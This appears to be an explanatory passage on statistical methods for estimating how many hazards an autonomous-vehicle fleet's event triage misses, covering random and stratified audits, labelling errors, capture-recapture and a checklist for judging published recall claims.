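Triage can find many hazards in total and still miss one type entirely. In an accounting study, Gronewald and colleagues tested detectors on a company ledger of about 280,000 entries with five planted types of anomaly. Three detectors each placed 98 anomalies, on average, among their first 100 entries, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were of one type, entries posted to a never-used account. A nearest-neighbour detector found only 34 anomalies, spread over at least two types.

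Gronewald and colleagues compare recall for each type with its own ceiling. The ledger had 336 entries with never-used accounts, so 100 reviews could cover at most 30% of them, and the three detectors reached 29%. To judge the whole list, they use fair-share recall:

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\min(f_t, c_t)}{c_t},$$

where $T$ is the number of types, $f_t$ is the number of anomalies of type $t$ found, and $c_t$ is that type's fair share of the reviews. With five large types and 100 reviews, each share is 20, and finds beyond the twentieth earn nothing. The three detectors scored at most 0.23 and the nearest-neighbour detector at least 0.28, which reverses their order.

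They also record how far down the list a reviewer must read to find the first anomaly of each type. On the public ledger described earlier, the nearest-neighbour detector found the most anomalies in the first 1,000 positions, about 215, but its first payment matched to an unrelated transaction was at position 4,641. A much simpler detector found only 67 in the first 1,000 but had found all eight types by position 1,386.

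Even a classifier trained on labels put none of the 20 mismatched payments in its first 1,000, while a simple comparison of each payment with the transaction it was supposed to settle put all 20 there. The classifier processed one entry at a time, but a mismatch shows only when two entries are compared. Similarly, more labels won't help a fleet's detector find school-bus violations if its features don't record the bus.

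The fleet's 60% recall could have the same kind of gap:

| Type of hazard (illustrative fleet) | Hazards | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stops and other near-collisions | 65 | 50 | 77% |
| Close passes of cyclists and pedestrians | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Driving into closed lanes | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Passing stopped school buses | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All types | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Gronewald and colleagues could calculate these figures because they knew where the anomalies were. A fleet can estimate them for any type of event that a simple rule can find in the logs. If the cars move near a stopped school bus only 30 times a month, reviewers can watch all 30 events and count the hazards. The team can then check how many of those hazards the general ranking had placed in its top 2,000. For types that nobody has thought of, the team has to sample at random.

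### What a random audit can show

An audit sample is a set of events drawn at random from those the triage left out. If a share $p$ of those events is hazardous, the chance that a sample of $n$ events contains no hazard is $(1-p)^n$. With 40 hazards among 98,000 events, $p$ is about 0.04%, and an audit of 1,000 events has about a 66% chance of finding none.

A clean audit still limits how many hazards there could be. The limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

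$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 1,000 clean events, the limit is 0.3% of 98,000, so the team can be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 294 hazards, but its recall could still be as low as 17%.

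Finding one or two hazards in the audit doesn't help much in estimating how many the triage missed. The table shows what could happen if it actually missed 40.

| Hazards in an audit of 1,000 (illustrative fleet) | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Upper limit on misses, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0 | 100% | 294 |
| 1 | 27% | 98 | 38% | 465 |
| 2 | 5% | 196 | 23% | 617 |

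No possible result gives an estimate close to 40. An audit of this size is better at detecting a large failure of the triage, since it would find about ten hazards if the triage had missed 1,000.

To show that the triage missed no more than 40 hazards, the team would need to review about $3 \times 98{,}000 / 40 = 7{,}350$ events and find no hazards, which would cost nearly 37,000 dollars at 5 dollars a review. If the triage had missed 40, an audit of that size would find about three of them on average and would have only a 5% chance of finding none. The team is likely to find none only if the triage missed far fewer. With 5 missed hazards, the chance is about 68%.

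The formula assumes that the team draws each event separately from the whole month. Watching ten events from each of 100 drives might save time, but it breaks this assumption. Salako and Muhammad point out that autonomous-vehicle logs cluster by route and weather, so ten events from one drive may give little more information than one. They also show that even an unreliable system can be fairly likely to go a long time without a failure if conditions stay easy. An audit that finds no missed hazards in a dry June is therefore weak evidence about how many the triage will miss in November.

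### Errors in the audit itself

An audit has the lowest share of hazards of any queue, so labelling mistakes distort it most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through the effect for online content that breaks a platform's rules. If the true rate is $\theta$, and labellers catch a share $r$ of violations and wrongly mark a share $w$ of harmless items, the measured rate is

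$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\theta + w(1-\theta).$$

With $\theta = 0.1\%$, $r = 90\%$ and $w = 0.1\%$, the measured rate is 0.19%, which is 90% too high. About half of the apparent violations are false, although the labellers are wrong about only one harmless item in a thousand.

In the invented fleet's audit, about 0.04% of events are true hazards. If reviewers wrongly confirm 2% of harmless events, as in an earlier example, an audit of 1,000 events would produce about 20 false hazards and usually no real ones. The team should send every event marked as a hazard in an audit to a second and third reviewer, which adds little work because there are so few. Reviewers also miss some real hazards, so the team should divide the number it finds by the share of hidden test hazards that reviewers catch.

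### Sample more heavily near the cut-off

If the ranking works well, most of the missed hazards lie just below the cut-off. A team can divide the unreviewed events into bands by score, called strata, and sample some bands more heavily. It then weights each audited event by one divided by its chance of selection, so that the event also represents similar events that nobody watched.

| Band (illustrative fleet) | Events | Missed hazards | Audited | Weight |
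|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 2,001 to 10,000 | 8,000 | 30 | 500 | 16 |
| Ranks 10,001 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 10 | 500 | 180 |

This audit finds about two hazards on average and has a 14% chance of finding none, compared with 66% for the plain random audit. If it finds two in the upper band and none in the lower band, the team estimates $2 \times 16 = 32$ missed hazards and a recall of $60/92$, or 65%. That is close to the truth, but a single hazard from the lower band would add 180 to the estimate and cut recall to 22%. The chance of drawing at least one is about 5%. Because of these rare draws, the typical error in the estimate falls only from about 62 hazards to 47.

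The best split, known as Neyman allocation, samples each band in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation in a band with hazard rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Here that would put about 340 reviews in the upper band and 660 in the lower one, with a typical error of about 45. The upper band would get fewer reviews in total but about six times as many per event. The team has to guess the hazard rates beforehand, from earlier audits or its calibration curve.

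*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) derives the same rule for choosing training examples in financial forecasting. It also shows that picking one representative from each cluster by a fixed rule doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. A team that reviews only the top event in each group of near-duplicates can't use those reviews to estimate what the rest of the group contains.

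Sampling by score can help more when positives are more common. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation in which a model looked for paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with companies. Drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Roughly 7% of those paragraphs were about wages, whereas about 0.04% of the fleet's unreviewed events are hazardous.

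### A weighted audit of driver warnings

A real example comes from TriDrive, a system that warns inattentive drivers, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring*, evaluated in September. The task differs from fleet triage, but the researchers faced the same question of how many events their system had missed. They compared three warning systems on about 54 hours of recorded driving and sampled it in two strata:

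- The alert stratum contains moments when at least one system gave a warning. The researchers rated 159 clips from it, with extra draws where the systems disagreed.
- The silent-background stratum contains moments more than 12.5 seconds from any warning. They rated 40 clips from it.

They divided the alerts into cells, according to which systems had warned and whether the car's driving assistance was on. The weight of clip $i$ was

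$$w_i = \frac{N_{\text{cell}} / N_{\text{covered}}}{\pi_i},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the clip's chance of selection, $N_{\text{cell}}$ is the number of alerts in its cell, and $N_{\text{covered}}$ is the number that came from drivers with some chance of selection. Estimated recall is then the weight of the events that a system caught divided by the weight of all events.

For example, all three systems warned at 74 moments of manual driving. Of these, 43 came from covered drivers, and the researchers rated six of them. If each of the 43 was equally likely to be drawn, each rated clip has a weight of $(74/43)/(6/43)$, or about 12.

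The factor of 74/43 adjusts for the other 31 alerts, which had no chance of selection. It assumes that those drivers' alerts resemble everyone else's, which can't be tested by weighting. The share of alerts that could be selected ranged from 58% to 94% across the cells. A fleet could create the same gap by auditing only some of its cars or cities, and can avoid it by giving every event a small chance of selection.

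The larger problem was the silent background, whose clips contained only five of the 53 events in the two strata. Those five made up 99.7% of the weight for driving with assistance on, and one alone made up 42.5%, so the recall estimates were unstable. One system's recall with assistance on was 0% at a strict setting and 41% at a looser one, with a 95% interval of 0% to 93%. One or two of the five events could account for the whole difference.

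Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat any comparison with fewer than 60 events as descriptive. They had 20 events from manual driving, and calculated that the smallest difference in recall they could reliably detect with these was 40 percentage points. More background clips would have helped most, even though nearly all would have been uneventful.

The rating process was also weaker than planned. A committee that agreed on one label per clip replaced the two independent raters, so nobody can measure how often the raters would have disagreed.

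### Driving that never became an event

An audit of the 98,000 unreviewed events covers only what the triggers saved. It would miss a car that passes a school bus without setting off a trigger, so a team also needs random samples of ordinary driving.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a cheap way to do this for police crash reports that mention a pregnancy. A keyword filter first selects likely reports. To estimate what the filter lost, the researchers ran a model over reports that it had rejected, and people checked the ones the model marked. If the filter rejected $M$ reports, the model screened $m$ of them and marked $k$, and people confirmed a share $c$ of those, then

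$$\text{missed by the filter} \approx M \times \frac{k}{m} \times c.$$

Suppose a fleet has a million ten-second stretches of driving with no trigger. A vision-language model screens 20,000 of them and marks 100, and reviewers confirm 2. The estimate is $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5\% \times 2\% = 100$ hazards, and it requires only 100 human reviews. With two confirmations, the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 360, and it would be higher still if the model misses hazards, as all the models tested earlier did.

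The researchers combined several years of data to estimate how often the filter missed reports, because a single chance finding could change one year's estimate severalfold. They could do this because they expected the filter's recall to depend on how police write, which changes little from year to year. A fleet can combine months of data in the same way as long as its triggers and driving software stay the same.

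### Capture-recapture with outside reports

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch carry marks. A fleet operator can estimate the number of hazards the same way, with the hazards its triage finds as the first catch and those reported by riders, police or the public as the second.

Suppose the triage finds 60 hazards, outside reports find 20, and 12 hazards are on both lists. The triage found 12 of the 20 that outsiders noticed, which suggests that it finds 60% of all hazards. The estimated total is

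$$\hat{n} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 20}{12} = 100,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the overlap. Together the lists contain 68 different hazards, so an estimated 32 are on neither.

This takes almost no extra work, because the company has to investigate the reports anyway. But 12 out of 20 is a small sample, so the triage's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the total between about 74 and 166.

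The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a hazard more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful because the triage and the public are both more likely to catch conspicuous events. Suppose 50 of the 100 hazards are conspicuous, such as a screeching stop, and 50 are quiet.

| Illustrative fleet | Hazards | Triage finds | Outsiders report | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
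| Conspicuous | 50 | 40 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Quiet | 50 | 20 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 20 | 15.2 |

The estimate is now $60 \times 20 / 15.2$, or about 79, so it leaves out 21 quiet hazards. The estimate can instead be too high if the triage mostly finds hard braking and the public mostly reports traffic violations, because the overlap shrinks. It also rises when staff fail to link a report to the right log, because the hazard then looks like one the triage missed.

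Crash data suggest that outside channels see an unusual selection of events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared autonomous-vehicle incidents in a database built from media reports with the collisions that companies must report to California. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month and the state recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for publication delays raised it to no more than 0.20. Such small counts would correlate weakly anyway, and the database also covers incidents outside California. Still, a fleet that used only news stories as its second list would measure recall only on newsworthy hazards.

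Incidents also entered the database an average of 170 days after they happened. A team should therefore wait several months before calculating the overlap, or recalculate it as reports arrive. The team can make separate estimates for conspicuous and inconspicuous hazards if it has enough reports of each.

### Test sets that flatter a detector

Proxy labels make recall easy to calculate, but the result only measures agreement with a rule, as in the tests by Le and colleagues and Guillen-Perez described earlier. A team can check a proxy against the hazards found through its audits and outside reports. If the rule marks only 10 of 40 confirmed hazards, recall measured against it gives very little information about whether the triage catches the other 30.

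Putting versions of the same scenario in both the training and test sets can also inflate results, as Adejumo and colleagues found. A team should keep all the data from each drive, driver and car in the same set. A simple classifier identified the driver from TriDrive's internal state 61% of the time in manual driving, compared with 25% for always guessing the most common driver.

A fleet should also split its data by time, for example by training on the months up to June and testing on July, because it will use the detector on data recorded after training. Results often weaken on new data. Wang and colleagues compared 16 forecasts with and without added measurements such as the distance to the car ahead, and only eight of the comparisons gave the same result on 60 drivers who were not in the training data.

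Every test also needs simple baselines with the same review budget, because a trained model may not beat them. Pavuluri's trained predictor, for example, did no better than an untrained one. Sensible baselines for a fleet are random order, hardest braking, shortest time-to-collision and the ranking already in use.

TriDrive had a similar result on one task. Its forecasts gave at least one second's notice of 13.0% of the demanding road situations that began while the driver was inattentive. A rule that assumes both vehicles keep their speed gave that much notice of 12.9%, with the same number of alerts per hour. The forecasts did better than simple rules on other tasks, so each claim should have its own baseline.

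### After a software change

Salako and Muhammad limit their reliability results to the period between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions, and the same limit applies to an audit. When the driving software changes, the cars may make new kinds of mistake, and clean events from the old version are no longer good evidence.

A fleet that audits 200 random events a month and updates its cars monthly audits only 200 events per software version. Finding no hazards among them shows only that the triage missed fewer than $3/200 \times 98{,}000$, or 1,470, hazards that month. The operator would do better to save some of the audit budget for the weeks after each major release, when the risk of a new fault is highest. For small updates, it can combine audits across versions if hazard rates on the same roads haven't changed noticeably.

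Testing a change to the triage alone takes much less work, because the hazards in last month's driving are the same whichever detector ranks them. The team can rescore the events it has already audited and keep their weights. Wang and colleagues used one set of rated clips to compare three systems in this way. A new ranking's recall is the weight of the confirmed hazards in its top 2,000 divided by the weight of all confirmed hazards. The team should set aside part of each audit for this and never train on it, or the new detector will look better than it is.

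The team can also keep a library of confirmed hazards and run it through every new version of the triage. If a school-bus event drops from rank 300 to rank 30,000, engineers can look for the cause before deploying the new version. The library tests only known kinds of hazard, so the team still needs random audits.

### A checklist for judging a published result

These questions apply equally to research papers and to vendors' claims.

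1. Who decided which events were hazardous? If a rule did, the result measures agreement with that rule.
2. How did the researchers look for hazards that the system missed? If they checked only flagged events, they can report precision but not recall.
3. How many hazards did the test contain? With 20, a measured recall of 60% is compatible with anything from about 36% to 81%.
4. What share of the test events was hazardous? If it was 20% and a fleet's share is 0.1%, recalculate the precision before using it.
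5. How many reviews does the result assume? Compare recall at that number with random review and with the ceiling.
6. Which types of hazard did the system never find? If the report gives only a total, assume that the commonest type dominates it.
7. Did the hazardous and harmless clips come from the same cameras and cities? If they didn't, the system may have learned to recognise the source.
8. Did whole drives stay on one side of the split, and did the test data come later than the training data? Check too that nobody chose thresholds or prompts using the test set.
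9. Does the system beat sorting by hardest braking, with the same number of reviews?
10. If the researchers weighted their sample, how much of the total weight does the heaviest event carry, and which cars, drivers or places had no chance of selection?
11. Which versions of the driving software and the triage did they test, and has either changed since?
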